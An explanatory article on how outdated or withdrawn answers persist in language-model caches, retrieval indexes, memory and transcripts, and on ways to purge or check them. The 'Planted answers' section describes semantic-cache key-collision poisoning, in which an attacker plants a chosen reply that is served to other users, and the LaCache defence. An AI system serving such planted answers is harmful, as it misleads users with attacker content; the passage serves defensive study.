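# Updating and Withdrawing Outdated Stored Answers in Language Model Systems

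## What does a language model system store, and how can an old answer outlive its correction?

A deployed language model system consists of a language model, which turns a text prompt into a reply, and ordinary software, which assembles the prompt and handles the reply. The software also stores finished answers, so that the operator need not pay for the same one twice, as well as documents for the model to read, notes about each user, and conversations. Anything that a system keeps and may use again is a *stored item*. A stored item is *stale* if it was right or permitted when the system stored it but no longer is. Staleness is a bigger problem when a system has several stores, as many do, because correcting one does not automatically correct the others.

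Suppose a pharmacy runs an assistant on its website. On Monday a customer asks whether she can take a medicine with a supplement. The software fetches the medicine's leaflet, which lists no interaction, and the model replies that she can take both. She emails the reply to her father. On Thursday the medicines regulator issues a safety notice saying that the supplement weakens the medicine and nobody should combine them. The pharmacy now has to deal with Monday's advice in a cache of answers, the leaflet, the assistant's notes on the customer, the conversation transcript and her father's inbox.

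### The answer in the cache

A *response cache* stores finished answers that a system can serve again without running the model. The simplest kind reuses an answer only when a question is repeated word for word. A *semantic cache* reuses an answer when a new question is similar in meaning to an old one. *Cache LLM Responses*, a guide from the database company Redis, shows an entry with the question, the answer, the dates of insertion and last update, and 768 numbers that represent the question. Speed is a large part of the appeal. In the guide's demonstration, answering a question took about 1.35 seconds with a model and 0.04 seconds from the cache.

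Those 768 numbers are an *embedding*, a list that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

This example uses embeddings of three numbers instead of 768, with invented values. "May I take the medicine with the supplement?" is $(3,4,0)$, "Is it safe to combine the two?" is $(4,3,0)$, and "When does the pharmacy close?" is $(0,3,4)$. Each vector has length 5. The two questions about the medicine score $(12+12)/25=0.96$, while the first question and the one about closing time score $12/25=0.48$. *MemBoost* (Köster, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves its own answers for reuse, with a match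 threshold of 0.95. *Best practices*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends the same threshold for medical, legal and financial uses. At 0.95, the paraphrase gets Monday's answer and the question about closing time does not.

Suppose a customer asks on Friday, "May I still take the medicine with the supplement after the safety notice?", and the question's embedding is $(3,4,1)$. Its similarity to Monday's question is 0.98, higher than that of the harmless paraphrase. These values are invented and do not show how a real embedding model would behave. However, the similarity formula does not account for an answer's date or truth, and in the Redis design the embedding represents only the question. A stricter threshold therefore helps prevent the system from returning an answer to a different question, but does little to prevent it from returning an outdated answer to the right one.

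The pharmacy's staff can change or remove a cache entry, but the customer probably doesn't know the cache exists. How long the entry lasts depends on a setting. Redis entries persist indefinitely by default. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a study of ways to cut the model costs of coding assistants, gives each entry a *time to live* (TTL), a fixed period after which it expires, so that answers do not outlast the code they describe. AWS suggests 24 hours for answers about documentation and policies. *Similarity cache*, documentation for a search product from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives a default of 48 hours and a maximum of six days. Monday's entry would still be in place on Thursday under the Redis default, but would have expired under Cloudflare's. Even then, if another customer had asked on Wednesday evening, the system would have drawn the same advice from the same leaflet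 and cached it again, so the old answer would still be there on Thursday.

### The leaflet, the notes, the transcript and the email

The leaflet sits in a document index. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means answering a question by first fetching relevant passages and giving them to the model. Beforehand, the software cuts each document into passages, computes an embedding for each and stores both. When a question arrives, the software embeds it, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and places their text in the prompt. The model then writes a reply from that text. Unlike with a response cache, the model runs each time, and it can give the old advice in new words for as long as the old leaflet is in the index.

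Whoever maintains the index can replace the leaflet, but until then the old passage normally stays. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on systems that carry information from one session to the next. It points out that an embedding used as a key does not record when its passage expired or what that passage superseded. But each passage has a known source document, which makes the index easier to correct than a store of summaries.

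*Agent memory* is a store outside the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) that an assistant writes to during use and reads in later sessions. After Monday's conversation, the pharmacy's assistant might save a line such as "takes the medicine and the supplement, no known conflict". On Friday the software adds that line to a new prompt because it looks relevant, but the line no longer mentions the leaflet. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can do well on tests of recall and still lack the attribution needed to check it later.

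Products differ in who can edit such notes and how long they last. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's saved memories until the user deletes them, while the details it draws from past chats can change over time. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves memory as individual topics during a conversation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), users can edit or delete these topics one by one, and Claude does not store health concerns unless the user allows it. By default, then, Claude might never save the note about the medicine. A pharmacy that builds its own assistant decides what to store, and might have good reasons to keep a record of what its customers take.

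The transcript holds the advice word for word. The customer can find it by opening the old conversation, and an assistant with access to past chats can find it by searching them. The transcript normally stays until the customer or the operator deletes it. If she returns to the same conversation on Friday, the software sends the earlier messages to the model again along with her new question. In its prompt caching guide, OpenAI advises developers to append new messages rather than rewrite earlier turns, because rewriting the history loses a discount on text the model has already processed. This saves money, but it also encourages developers to leave Monday's sentence in place and add the correction below it.

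The pharmacy cannot find the email to her father by key or search, and cannot change it. The email lasts as long as he keeps it. Research offers little help. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues describe any way to roll back the effects of a bad record, and they judge that undoing outside effects, such as a payment already made, is even rarer.

### A cache that holds no answers

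Vendors also use "cache" for a *prefix cache*, or key-value cache, which cannot return Monday's advice because it stores only the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing the opening part of a prompt. If a later prompt opens with exactly the same text, the model skips that part of the work and then generates a new reply as usual. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, entries last five minutes or one hour, renewed at each use, and the reply is identical to the one a user would get without the cache. OpenAI's newer models keep entries for at least 30 minutes or, at a higher price, at least 12 hours.

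Suppose the pharmacy's prompt opens with the text of the leaflet. Once the staff replace the leaflet, the opening changes, and the system cannot reuse the numbers it computed for the old one. Those numbers may remain on OpenAI's machines for some time, since changing a request does not necessarily delete an existing cache entry. Ding and colleagues list cached prompts among the places where a document's influence remains after the document is removed from an index. This is true of a prefix cache only in a limited sense, because the system can use the old numbers only if a prompt still contains the old leaflet.

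An old instruction can also stay in force during a running session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, edits to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the company's coding assistant, do not apply in the middle of a session. The conversation may therefore continue under the old instruction after someone corrects the file.

### Overwriting, invalidating, deleting and retracting

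*Overwriting* a stored item replaces its content. *Invalidating* it stops the system from reusing it, and *deleting* it removes it from storage. *Retracting* it means withdrawing it and reaching those who hold copies. People may say "we've taken it down" for any of these, but each can succeed while the others fail.

Overwriting works on one entry at a time. Redis computes an entry's key from the wording of the question and any filters on it, such as a user or a product category. A new answer stored under Monday's exact question therefore replaces the old one. If another customer had asked on Tuesday in words too different to match Monday's, her question would have its own key, and the old advice would remain there. It would also remain in any entry that stored the same question with a different filter, such as another branch of the pharmacy.

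Invalidating a stored answer can stop its reuse without deleting its text. When an operator purges Cloudflare's cache, the company changes the internal key so that new questions no longer find earlier answers, but this doesn't guarantee that those answers are erased. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, pausing Claude's memory stops the use of stored memories but keeps them, while resetting it deletes them permanently. An operator may well prefer to mark an item as invalid and keep it, for instance as a record for auditors, a practice generally known as *soft deletion*.

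Deleting information completely from one store can change nothing for the user if other stores still hold it. OpenAI warns in its help pages on ChatGPT's memory that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory made from it. A user who wants the information gone has to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Saved memories made from chats are *derived items*, which the system makes from other stored items. The order of deletion also matters. If the pharmacy deletes the cached answer on Thursday morning but doesn't replace the leaflet until the afternoon, a customer who asks at noon gets the old advice, which the system generates again from the old leaflet and caches with Thursday's date.

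Retraction can also succeed without a change to the cache. A pharmacist could phone the customer, who warns her father, and the two people who acted on Monday's advice would be safe, but the next person to ask would still get the same advice from the cache.

### Facts, rules and safety fixes

Thursday's notice is a changed fact, although strictly only the evidence changed, since the supplement presumably weakened the medicine on Monday too. With a changed fact, there is something to check the stored answer against. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses such a check to measure error. It defines a *cache-induced stale error* as a wrong answer from the cache that a fresh retrieval would have got right. This definition suits a system that searches the open web. In the pharmacy's system, however, a fresh retrieval would also be wrong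 as long as the index contains the old leaflet, so the bad answer would not count as the cache's error.

Checking a stored answer against the facts does not show whether a rule has changed. If the regulator had said nothing, but the pharmacy had decided that its assistant should refer all questions about interactions to a pharmacist, Monday's answer would still be true, but the assistant would no longer be allowed to give it. Comparing the answer with the leaflet, or with any other source about the medicine, would not reveal the problem, so somebody has to connect the stored answer with the new rule.

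The remaining trigger is a *safety fix*, a change to a model, its instructions, its filters or its documents meant to stop a harmful output. Say a tester finds that a particular phrasing gets the assistant to recommend a dangerous dose, and the pharmacy adds a filter to the model's output. If the cache already holds such a reply, and the filter checks only newly generated text, the system sends that reply unchecked. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) argues that the similarity of two questions is not enough to decide whether an old reply is safe to reuse, and proposes deciding for each request whether to reuse the reply, verify it or generate a new one.

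Whichever trigger applies, a plain store does not detect the change itself, so a person or program has to notify it, and some notices go missing. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measured the effect of missing notices in a system that reuses earlier reasoning. When all changes were announced, the full system served no stale answers. Invalidation alone served 125 stale answers per 10,000 questions when 80 per cent of the changes were announced, 325 when half were, and 810 when none were. Missing a fifth of the notices therefore produced about 15 per cent as many stale answers as missing all of them. That error rate might be tolerable for a shop's opening hours.

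### Why a new model does not clear the stores

Improving the model does not necessarily correct outdated answers stored outside it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides what an assistant retains into internal memory, such as the weights, and external memory, such as indexes and text records. Retraining or patching a model changes the weights. A response cache answers without running the model, so the new weights don't affect the answer to a cached question. With RAG or agent memory, the new model does run, but its prompt still contains the old leaflet or note. The model might detect a contradiction with what it learned in training, but the pharmacy instructed it to answer from the leaflet, and a model that follows instructions well may repeat the old advice more faithfully than its predecessor.

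Anthropic keeps a separate prefix cache for each model, so switching models forces a full recomputation. By contrast, the key of a Redis response entry contains the question and the filters, so an answer from the old model remains available after the switch unless the developer adds the model's version as a filter.

Clearing the stores does not change the weights. If the model's training text included years of leaflets and web pages that called the combination safe, the model has only that training to rely on once the index is empty, and it may well repeat Monday's answer even though no stored item contains it. The pharmacy can't delete the claim from the weights as it would delete a row from a table. Ding and colleagues write that "Parametric memory has no tombstone", meaning the marker a database uses to record that an entry is gone. Editing many facts in the weights also tends to damage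 other things the model has learned. Some experimental assistants store what they learn during use in small add-on sets of weights. This confines a bad update to the add-on, but Ding and colleagues found no such system that could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse only that update. For the pharmacy, adding the safety notice to the index is therefore a better remedy than emptying it, because the model then has the current advice available when it answers.

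## When does a cache reuse an old answer, and how is its age judged?

To look up an answer, a semantic cache embeds the new question, finds the closest stored question and compares their similarity with the threshold. If the similarity is high enough, the cache returns the stored answer (a *hit*). If not, the system runs the model, sends the customer the new reply and stores it under her question (a *miss*). The similarity test checks only whether the stored answer fits the question, so the cache needs a separate check on whether the answer is still correct.

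The answer a customer gets can depend on which question was asked first, because question A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. Suppose the embeddings of A and B are 25 degrees apart, and C lies another 25 degrees beyond B. The cosine similarity is then 0.91 between B and each of the others, but only 0.64 between A and C. Biton and Friedman (2026), in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, chose a threshold of 0.88 for near-duplicates. At that threshold B matches both A and C, so if only one of them is in the cache, a customer who asks B gets that question's answer. Biton and Friedman found such triples in their data, so they could not sort questions cleanly into groups that share an answer.

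### Similar questions with different answers

Questions with different answers can score higher for similarity than questions with the same answer, so a single threshold can't reliably separate them. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* gives a score of 0.95 for "iPhone 16 price?" and "iPhone 16 Pro price?", enough for a hit even under the strict threshold that AWS recommends for medical uses. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) list "best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" at 0.89, and a human reviewer accepted one answer for both. The scores may come from different embedding models, so they are only loosely comparable.

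Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, found the same overlap on a single benchmark of 45,000 classification prompts. Correct and incorrect matches covered much the same range of similarity, and the best threshold varied widely from one stored question to another. Their system, vCache, therefore learns a separate rule for each stored question while it runs. The operator chooses a maximum error rate $\delta$, say 1 per cent. When a new question lands near a stored one, vCache sometimes runs the model anyway, and records how similar the questions were and whether the fresh answer matched the stored one. From these records it fits an S-shaped curve that gives the probability $p$ of a match at each level of similarity. It then runs the model with a probability of at least

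$$\tau=\frac{(1-\delta)-p}{1-p}.$$

If every fresh answer counts as correct, the overall chance of a correct reply is $\tau+(1-\tau)p$, and the formula's value of $\tau$ makes this exactly $1-\delta$. If $p$ is 0.95 and $\delta$ is 0.01, $\tau$ is 0.8, so vCache serves the stored answer one time in five and its replies are correct $0.8+0.2\times0.95=99$ per cent of the time. Once $p$ reaches 0.99, vCache no longer has to run the model. It may have few records for any one question, so it uses a deliberately low estimate of $p$.

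Schroeder and colleagues prove that this keeps the error rate below $\delta$ if the S-shaped curve fits and all questions come independently from one unchanging distribution. A safety notice violates the second condition. The proof also defines a correct answer as the one the model would give now, so as long as the old leaflet is in the pharmacy's index, the fresh reply agrees with Monday's and vCache counts Monday's answer as correct. *Many Steps into One* reports that in its re-implementation of vCache, between 62 and 92 per cent of hits were wrong when checked against reference answers, because the model behind the cache was itself right only 8 to 38 per cent of the time.

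After the staff replace the leaflet, the model's new replies will start to disagree with Monday's answer, but vCache can detect this only when it runs the model. If dozens of customers asked about the combination before Thursday and each check confirmed the old advice, $\tau$ for that question may be close to zero. vCache checks an answer less often as confirmations accumulate, which is sensible if the fact is fixed but delays detection if it has just changed.

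vCache's promised error rate is also easy to misread, because it is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, including those the model answered afresh. On a stream of 120,000 web searches with $\delta$ at 1 per cent, Cui and colleagues measured a hit rate of 3.5 per cent. At that hit rate, nearly three in ten cached answers could be wrong without the error rate exceeding 1 per cent.

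Cui and colleagues found that vCache made only 12 to 55 per cent of the errors it was allowed on three streams of shuffled questions, largely because it doesn't reuse a stored answer until the question has at least four recorded comparisons. Across five streams and three error limits, it stayed within the limit in 14 of 15 cases and reached 1.43 times the limit in the other. A fixed threshold of 0.97 exceeded the limit in six cases, once by a factor of ten. Even at 0.99, the worst error was five times the limit.

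Later work mostly tries to get more cache hits under the same error bound. *MVR-cache* (2026) compares questions part by part, with several embeddings each, and reduces the cost of running the model by up to 6 per cent. Cui and colleagues keep the ordinary similarity measure but pool the records of paraphrases, which gave 40 per cent more hits than vCache on the shuffled streams and stayed within the error bound in all 15 cases. Their system, Surplus, also audits the cache by sending the model a random share of the questions that the cache would otherwise answer. This is probably the more valuable feature for the pharmacy, because it occasionally rechecks even well-established answers. However, an audit only helps if the model's input includes the new leaflet, and the drifting streams in the tests changed the mix of questions but not the right answers.

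### Checking near matches in the background

Asking a second language model whether a stored answer suits a new question would catch many bad matches, but the customer would have to wait for the check. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, an Apple system that runs this check after the customer has her reply. Krites has two caches. The *static* cache is read-only and holds answers to frequent questions. The operator prepares these answers offline with a larger model or human review. The *dynamic* cache stores ordinary replies during use.

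When a customer's question falls just short of the threshold for reusing a vetted answer, Krites replies as any cache would, from the dynamic cache or by running the model. In the background, a judge model reads the customer's question along with the nearest vetted question and its answer, and decides whether that answer would have been suitable. If so, Krites stores the vetted answer in the dynamic cache under the customer's wording, so the next person who phrases the question that way gets that answer immediately.

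In simulations, this raised the share of requests that received a vetted answer from 8.2 to 19.4 per cent for chat prompts, and from 2.2 to 8.6 per cent for web searches. The simulations used the benchmark's own labels in place of a judge, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller with a real judge. Separately, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 borderline pairs, but 100 pairs are too few to show how often rare mistakes occur, and a mistaken approval gets reused. When Cui and colleagues gave Krites perfect labels for its judge, it still exceeded the error budget in nine of 15 cases, presumably because a plain threshold still decides the direct hits.

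A pharmacy would want to vet its advice on drug interactions and keep it in a static cache. If Monday's answer came from there, correcting the vetted entry on Thursday would leave copies of the old answer in the dynamic cache under every wording the judge had approved, until the cache dropped them. The background check can also undo a correction. For example, the model might give a customer the new advice on Thursday afternoon, before anyone has corrected the vetted entry. The judge compares her question with the vetted answer, without access to the newer reply, and approves. Krites then overwrites the new advice with the old. Singh and colleagues mention a timestamp check that would protect newer entries from this, but they make it optional for operators.

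### From a fixed lifetime to an estimate of staleness

The simplest rule about age is a time to live (TTL), such as AWS's 24 hours for policies. The operator can set one without knowing anything about the subject, but one period rarely suits every subject, since a share price can change in seconds and a capital city may stay the same for centuries.

A full cache must also drop entries to make room, but this is a poor safeguard against the old answers that matter most. Biton and Friedman compared ways of choosing what to drop on nine public workloads, and those that keep the most frequently used entries generally gave the most hits. A cache that follows such a rule drops wrong advice last when many customers ask for it.

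FreshCache, the system in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching*, published in July 2026, estimates how likely an item is to be out of date and reuses it only if the estimate is within a set budget. It is for systems that search the open web, and stores three things:

- Tier 1 holds finished answers, with a budget of 0.10.
- Tier 2 holds the list of web addresses that a search returned, with a budget of 0.20. Reusing it saves the search, but the system still obtains the pages and writes a new answer.
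- Tier 3 holds the text of the pages, with a budget of 0.35.

If an answer is too risky to reuse, the system tries the list of addresses, and then the individual pages. A simple classifier assigns each question to one of five classes, from "timeless" to "real time". For each class, the developers measured how fast web pages change and expressed it as a *half-life* $h$, the time after which half the pages will have changed. The probability that a page has changed after time $t$ is

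$$P_{\text{content}}=1-2^{-t/h}.$$

Answers and address lists seem to go out of date faster than single pages, so FreshCache adjusts the figure with a multiplier $m$, set at 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for lists and 1 for pages.

$$P(\text{stale})=1-(1-P_{\text{content}})^m=1-2^{-mt/h}$$

Setting this equal to the budget $\varepsilon$ and solving for $t$ gives the longest time for which the system may reuse an item.

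$$t_{\max}=\frac{h}{m}\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The limit is $(384/1.5)\times0.152$, or about 39 hours, for an answer in the class with a half-life of 16 days (384 hours), and about 18 minutes for one with a half-life of 3 hours. The other limits are calculated the same way from the published constants.

| Class | Half-life | Answer | List of addresses | Page text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
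| Timeless (history, definitions) | 22 days | 53 hours | 5.9 days | 13.7 days |
| Slow (company and policy facts) | 16 days | 39 hours | 4.3 days | 9.9 days |
| Medium (news, finance) | 15 hours | 91 minutes | 4 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Fast (live scores, prices) | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Real time (traffic, weather) | 30 seconds | never stored | never stored | never stored |

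Within a class, the estimate depends only on age, so the formula in effect gives each class and tier its own TTL. This improves on a single TTL for everything, mainly because it is based on measured rates of change. The results can be odd. For example, the developers say a cache can reuse an answer about a country's capital for months, but their own budget allows only 53 hours.

The limits are too generous for the pharmacy. Policy facts are in the 16-day class, and advice from a leaflet would presumably go there too. If the regulator reversed the advice one minute after the cache stored it, customers could keep hearing the old version for nearly 39 hours, longer than under AWS's flat 24 hours. Applying the same 10 per cent budget to every answer also treats a wrong opening time and a dangerous combination of drugs as equally serious. On Thursday the pharmacy knows that the advice has changed,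 but the formula still assigns the stored answer a low risk based on its age. To use that knowledge, the pharmacy needs a purge or a new version key, which the next section covers.

FreshCache also defines a stored answer as stale if one of its source pages has changed. But a safety notice usually appears on its own page, so if the old leaflet stays online unaltered, the answer made from it still counts as fresh.

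### How well does FreshCache work?

The developers built a benchmark, FreshCache-Bench, from three published question sets and some Korean questions made from templates. They report 8,072 base queries, although their counts by language add up to 6,258, and 31,201 queries including paraphrases. For each base query, they ran a web search, saved the resulting pages, and revisited them after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days. They counted a page as changed if its *hash*, a short code computed from its main text, was different.

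The best results come from a version that adds a small neural network to the formula. The network takes 25 inputs, such as the age of the item, the type of answer and how often pages on the same website change, so it can treat two questions in the same class differently. When the stored material was 24 hours old, this version avoided 97 per cent of searches, and only 0.1 per cent of its hits were stale, meaning that they relied on a page whose hash had changed. The formula alone avoided 98 per cent of searches, but 3.3 per cent of its hits were stale. A cache with a fixed TTL for each class avoided 72 per cent of searches, and 14.9 per cent of its hits were stale. vCache, which does not take age into account, avoided 47 per cent of searches, and 7.2 per cent of its hits were stale.

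A page's hash can change without making the stored answer wrong, for example when the page has a new banner or visitor count. The developers gave 396 changed pages and their questions to a language model with 3 billion parameters, which classified 34.3 per cent of the changes as making the stored answer wrong. They conclude that the true error rate is closer to 0.034 per cent. However, a model this small is unreliable at detecting whether a revised page contradicts an answer, and the sample is too small to support such a precise figure.

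Mismatched questions are a bigger concern, because the benchmark records no stale error when FreshCache answers a question with the reply to a different one, as long as the pages behind that reply have not changed. FreshCache accepts answers at a similarity of just 0.40 if they also pass a check that both questions mention the same names. In a test with 20 misleading pairs, all 20 met the similarity threshold, and the name check stopped 15. One pair that passed matched "Who did King Oedipus marry?" with a question about which Beatle produced *Life of Brian*.

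This may well inflate the savings. In the medium class, one run of the formula-based version started with an empty cache and reused a stored list of addresses for 7,582 of 7,626 queries. Only the other 44 queries led to a search, but there were about 2,000 base queries, so many of the reused lists probably came from a search for a different base query.

The neural network also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of question. On EvolvingQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, it reused answers for 15.6 per cent of questions, and 29.2 per cent of those answers were wrong where a fresh search would have been right. On DailyQA, which covers sports, finance and current events, it reused almost nothing. The formula alone reused answers for 25.1 per cent of DailyQA questions, and 16.3 per cent of those answers were wrong in the same sense. The developers recommend using the formula instead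 of the network for unfamiliar kinds of question. None of these tests used live traffic, in which some questions recur thousands of times and a single wrong stored answer reaches everyone who asks.

A cache could avoid estimates by checking with each website whether a page has changed. The standard method is a *conditional request*, which tells the server to send the page only if it differs from the stored version. The developers tried this on 53 pages whose servers had supplied the necessary labels. The servers confirmed that the page was unchanged in only 11.3 per cent of cases, and in most of the others they sent the whole page again. The requests took 565 milliseconds on average, against a median of 915 for obtaining a page from scratch, so the check saved little time even when it worked. A pharmacy that keeps its own leaflets can check more easily, by comparing versions in its own database.

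### Planted answers

When many people share a cache, one of them can deliberately plant a wrong answer for the others. In a *key collision*, an attacker submits a question that the cache will match to one somebody else is likely to ask, but that makes the model give a reply the attacker has chosen. The cache stores this reply and returns it to the next person who asks the targeted question. That person never sees the attacker's question, and the reply may be only minutes old, so an age limit would not remove it in time.

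Matching by meaning appears to make it easier for a cache to return an answer stored for a different question. A system that looks up answers by exact wording can use keys that change completely when one letter changes, which makes it impractical to find a second text with the same key. A semantic cache instead has to give paraphrases keys similar to the original's. Looser matching lets it serve more paraphrases, but also makes it easier for an unrelated question to match.

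*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to ease this trade-off by checking the answer as well as the question, because an attacker fully controls the question but has much less control over the model's reply. When LaCache finds a matching question, a small model drafts the first 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of a new reply. The cache serves the stored answer only if its opening is similar to the draft.

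Without a defence, between 79 and 95 per cent of the planted answers in the main tests reached the targeted question. LaCache cut this to at most 4 per cent, although one further type of attack still succeeded 14 per cent of the time. It also reduced the hit rate for legitimate paraphrases, from 100 to 93 per cent with one embedding model and from 95 to 85 per cent with another. Drafting the opening takes extra computation on each match, but the researchers estimate that LaCache retains 73 to 97 per cent of an ordinary cache's savings.

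Liang and colleagues prove that the check will very probably catch a planted answer if it differs clearly in meaning from the genuine one and the difference shows in its opening. The proof does not cover subtle misinformation that is close in meaning to the truth. Answers that start out correct and go wrong later are harder to stop, and in one test of such answers 17 per cent of all attempts succeeded.

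LaCache might also catch some outdated answers by accident. If the small model has the new leaflet in its prompt, its draft on Friday would begin with a warning, while Monday's answer begins with reassurance. But "you can take them together" and "you cannot take them together" differ by a few letters, and an embedding model may well place them close enough for LaCache to reuse the old answer.

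## How can a policy change or safety fix reach answers already in a cache?

When the regulator publishes its notice on Thursday, the pharmacy's staff know that Monday's advice is wrong and no longer have to estimate from an answer's age whether it is stale. But they don't know how many cache entries contain that advice, because customers may have phrased the question in dozens of ways. They can change the cache key so that lookups no longer find old answers, delete answers by subject, delete them automatically when a source document changes, or check each answer before serving it.

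### Putting versions in the key

The pharmacy can add the versions of its rules, model and leaflets to every key.

```
key = (question, rules=17, model=4, leaflets=52)
answer = cache.get(key)
```

After replacing the medicine's leaflet, the staff raise the leaflet version from 52 to 53. Lookups now use the new number, so they find nothing stored under 52. The old entries take up space until they expire, but nobody has to find and delete them. The same method works for a changed rule or a safety fix.

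The main drawback is that good answers are lost too. If one version number covers all the leaflets, correcting one leaflet makes every other answer unavailable, even the one about opening hours. AWS estimates that one gigabyte holds about 170,000 entries, and uses 1.5 cents as an example price for a model call. At that price, regenerating a full gigabyte would cost about $2,550, although customers would probably never repeat many of the questions. The sudden load may be a bigger problem, because a version change makes all the entries unavailable at once. AWS advises developers to vary each TTL randomly by up to an hour so that entries don't all expire together.

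Giving each leaflet its own number limits the loss, but the software then has to know which leaflets a question involves before it can build the key. To find out, it usually has to search the index first, which uses up some of the time the cache saves.

Version keys typically fail because someone edits a prompt or leaflet and forgets to raise the number. Using a hash of the text as the version avoids this, but then even correcting a comma empties the cache. A semantic cache also has to match the version exactly, for example with a filter in Redis. Adding "rules 17" to the question doesn't work, because the same question with "rules 18" will probably have almost the same embedding.

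### Purging by tag or keyword

A tag is a label that the software stores with an entry.

```
cache.set(question, answer, tags=["leaflet-212"])

for entry in cache.find(tag="leaflet-212"):
    cache.delete(entry)
```

The software chooses which leaflet passages to put in the prompt, so it can tag each cached answer with the leaflets used. One command can then delete every answer tagged with a particular medicine's leaflet, however customers worded their questions, and leave unrelated answers, such as one about opening hours, in the cache. This also deletes correct answers based on the same leaflet, such as advice on how to store the tablets.

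The usual weakness of purging by tag is that some answers lack the relevant tag. A purge of leaflet 212 would miss an answer that came from the supplement's leaflet alone, or one that came from the model's training with no leaflet. Copies need tags too, so a system like Krites, which stores a vetted answer again under each new wording of a question, would have to copy the tags every time.

AWS recommends tags for deciding what to cache and for improving matches. For purging, its guidance gives a function that deletes entries whose stored question contains a keyword. If the staff purge "supplement", the function deletes Monday's question. But it would leave the old advice in a separate entry for "Is it safe to combine the two?", even if the answer names the supplement, because it searches only the questions. The function also misses questions that use brand names, misspellings or other languages,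 and it deletes the correct answer to "How much does the supplement cost?"

For longer conversations, AWS advises combining the question with relevant facts from earlier messages before caching it. This would put the word into some of these entries, but not those where the customer used only a brand name. Searching by similarity would find more paraphrases, but staff would again have to choose a threshold, and "Is it safe to combine the two?" may not be close to anything they think to search for.

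### Purging when the source changes

A purge can also start automatically when someone changes the source document.

```
when the database saves a new version of leaflet L:
    send "purge L" to every cache server

when a cache server receives "purge L":
    delete all entries tagged L
```

*Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (Nishtala, Fugal and colleagues, 2013) describes a very large system of this kind, which kept copies of database records in memory. Each command that changed a record also listed the cache keys to delete. A program on each database server read the log of completed changes and sent the deletions to every group of cache servers in the region. The log was permanent, so the program could resend deletions that were lost or sent to the wrong server. Previously, such errors had often forced Facebook to restart the whole cache, which was slow and disruptive. The method created a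 lot of traffic for little effect, since only 4 per cent of the deletions removed anything.

Event purges work only for changes that pass through the connected database. The regulator's notice appears on the regulator's website, so it triggers no purge until the pharmacy loads it, and a new model or output filter may not trigger one at all. Purges also lag behind the changes that trigger them. Uber found that TTLs and change events did not keep its caches consistent enough for some of its services. Its engineers were also tempted to lengthen TTLs to get more cache hits, which led to more stale values. A short TTL is still worth having alongside event purges, because it limits how long a stale answer stays in the cache if a purge message is lost.

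### Checking an answer before serving it

The software can also leave old answers in the cache and check each one when a customer asks for it.

```
entry = cache.get(question)
if entry and entry.rules == current_rules()
         and passes_filters(question, entry.answer):
    return entry.answer
return run_model(question)
```

Comparing version numbers takes almost no time but, like putting the version in the cache key, it discards old answers that are still good. Running the current filters on the stored text is slower but more selective. If the pharmacy adds a filter against dangerous doses, it can skip the version comparison for that change and discard only the answers that fail the filter.

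The filter has to run on every hit, and one that uses a language model could easily take longer than the cache lookup itself. If the pharmacy records which version of the filter an answer last passed, each answer needs only one check per fix.

A filter can miss an answer it was not designed to catch. For example, a filter that checks for dangerous doses will pass "you can take them together", because the sentence contains no dose. The filter would have to compare the answer with Thursday's notice to catch it, which may take nearly as much computation as generating a new answer.

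### What commercial gateways check

Many companies buy caching as part of a *gateway*, software that sits between an application and the model and can add filters and usage limits. Some gateways can leave the *system message*, or system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, out of the lookup. Azure API Management compares the embedding of the new prompt with those of earlier prompts. Microsoft recommends removing system messages first, although this setting is off by default. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, leaves them out by default. If the pharmacy rewrites its system prompt to refer all questions about interactions to a pharmacist, the lookup doesn't change on a gateway that excludes system messages, so the old answers still match.

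Kong's *AI Semantic Cache* embeds only one message from the conversation by default, so the system prompt would probably not be part of the comparison, even though the default settings do not exclude it. Operators can choose to embed more messages, but including the system prompt does not replace a version number, because changing one sentence in a long prompt may barely alter the embedding.

A better option on Azure is the `vary-by` setting, which divides the cache into partitions. Microsoft suggests using it to keep users' answers apart, but the pharmacy could also include its rules version. According to Microsoft, Azure's step for storing answers accepts only a lifetime in seconds and has no field for tags. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* describes Amazon's cache as also matching on the question's embedding. Developers can add tag or numeric filters, which could hold a version.

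Kong, Microsoft and Amazon do not promise that a cached answer will pass through the output filters again. The diagram in Kong's *AI Semantic Cache Policy* shows a matching answer going straight from the vector database to the user. Microsoft warns that cached answers can be "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe" and tells operators to add safeguards, but the filter it names checks incoming prompts for attacks. Amazon's product is a database that the developer's own code queries, so that code determines whether a filter runs.

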